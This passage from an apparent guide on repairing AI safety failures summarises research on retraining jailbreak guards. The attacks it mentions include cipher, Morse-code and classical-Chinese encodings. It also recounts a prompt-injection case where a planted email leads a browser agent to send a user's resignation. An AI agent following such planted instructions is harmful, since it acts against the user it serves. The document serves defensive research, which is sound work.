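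Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes some precautions against training on the tests. Many of the test scenarios are new in every run, so there is no fixed list to train on. The public test sets that Anthropic used contain canary strings, which are unique character sequences that let developers find copies of a test and exclude them from training. Anthropic also avoided building training tasks that closely copy those tests. A developer who generates prompts with a language model needs a similar rule, because the model may produce near-copies of a test it was given as an example.

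### When similar prompts are the right repair

Some faults are narrow. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible when a model is vulnerable to one specific jailbreak. General lessons about ethics are unlikely to teach a model that a particular cipher hides a request for a bomb recipe, but a few hundred examples of the cipher may.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well this works for six known attack strategies. They assumed a developer had seen one successful example of each. For each example, a language model summarized the strategy and wrote 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then trained an input guard (a classifier that screens prompts) on these imitations and on harmless queries from real users.

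Attack success fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind as those in training and by 93.6% on variants that training hadn't included. For example, the guard was trained on requests written in a Caesar cipher or as character codes, then tested on requests in Morse code. Another defense, which had a model write text-matching rules, did well on the original attacks but noticeably worse on the variants.

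Without the imitations, the guard still let through 12% of attacks, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on all 1,000 imitations per strategy. Peng and colleagues had repeated the single observed example until both training sets were the same size, so the gain came from the variety of examples rather than their number. The system refused only slightly more harmless queries, but the harmless queries used in the test came from the same collection as the harmless training data and weren't chosen to resemble attacks.

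Defenses like this also need regular updates. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and found that the share it missed grew from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut misses from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms held at 0.1%. This works while attacks change gradually, but a detector can't correctly label a kind of attack it doesn't recognize. To catch those attacks, Piet and colleagues separate the suspicious wording from the request, attach it to several questions known to be harmful, and check whether the model now answers them. That test would also help a developer diagnose a failure, because it shows whether the wording alone can cause it.

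### A repair system in use

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated a commercial guard model at Sangfor Technologies since April 2026. When the model fails because an attack takes a new form, such as a request in classical Chinese, the system rewrites existing harmful and harmless requests in that form, across ten categories of harm. When it fails because the content is new, such as a request for help with gambling, the system imitates at least 30 real examples and pairs them with harmless requests on the same subject.

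Each round produces about 4,000 examples. The current guard classifies each one eight times, and the system keeps every example the guard got wrong or was unsure about at least once, plus a sample of easy ones. In the gambling round, a guard whose new data contained only the 2,080 difficult examples caught 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless ones. Adding 660 easy examples raised the first figure to 99% and lowered the second to 1.5%, about as good as training on all 4,000. Repairing a guard with only its failures can therefore introduce the opposite kind of mistake.

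The system closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months. A typical repair took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The exception was an attack in a less widely spoken language, in which the models that generate the data are weak. The paper appears to report the same scores that were used to decide whether a guard was ready for release, so they may be slightly optimistic. But the guard also did well on three published attacks that the researchers reproduced separately.

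A failure has to be found before it can be repaired, and automatic detection can miss it. *AdaptiveGuard (2025)* updates a guard automatically whenever its detector flags an input as unlike the training data. In Ming and colleagues' comparison, the detector never flagged two new kinds of misinformation, because they looked like ordinary text. User reports and people reading samples of traffic are more likely to catch failures like these.

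Agents need the same kind of loop for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find such attacks on its browser agent. In one attack, a user asks for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email makes the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that had worked and released it to all users. OpenAI gives no success rates and doesn't expect anyone ever to solve the problem completely.

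Peng and colleagues note that rapid response suits cases in which each failure does little harm, because the developer has to see an attack before repairing it. Most of this evidence also concerns guards, whereas retraining a student can change its behavior on any prompt. A sensible compromise is to update a guard within a day and add the repair to the student's next training set.

### A repair loop with one untouched test set

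To choose between similar and different prompts, the developer needs to know how far the fault extends. They could vary the Brazilian script one feature at a time, changing the programming language, then the human language, then the format, then the kind of private information. If the student fails only on Portuguese scripts, similar prompts are probably enough. If the student also helps someone work out a stranger's daily routine from running data, the fault is broader, and the new prompts should present the same principle in many settings, with answers that explain it. Documents about the policy, covered earlier, are another option for a broad fault.

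The whole loop could run as follows:

1. Before the first repair, divide the test prompts into a working set and a sealed set. Build the sealed set from different scenarios, and don't use it to write prompts, choose settings or diagnose failures.
2. Reproduce the new failure, run the five checks and measure how far the fault extends. Add the failed request and some variants to the working set.
3. Write the repair batch without copying from either test set. Include permitted requests and some prompts that the student already handles.
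4. Have the teacher answer, then have it or a stronger model rewrite each answer with the clause in view. Read a sample.
5. Train a new student from the original starting model on the old data plus the batch. Ming and colleagues do this in every round, so they can discard a bad repair completely.
6. Run the working set, including every failure from earlier rounds, and check over-refusal too. If the student still fails, go back to step 2.
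7. Run the sealed set once, on the student that the developer intends to release.

If the failure rate falls sharply on the working set but barely moves on the sealed one, the repair has probably fixed only the symptom. The developer can then reasonably read the sealed failures, but once read, those prompts belong in the working set and the developer has to write a new sealed set.

A sealed set also loses its value if the developer uses it to choose among students. Suppose ten students all have a true failure rate of 10%, and each takes the same 400-prompt test. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured failure rate among the ten will be about 7.7% on average. The developer would see an improvement of more than two percentage points where none exists.
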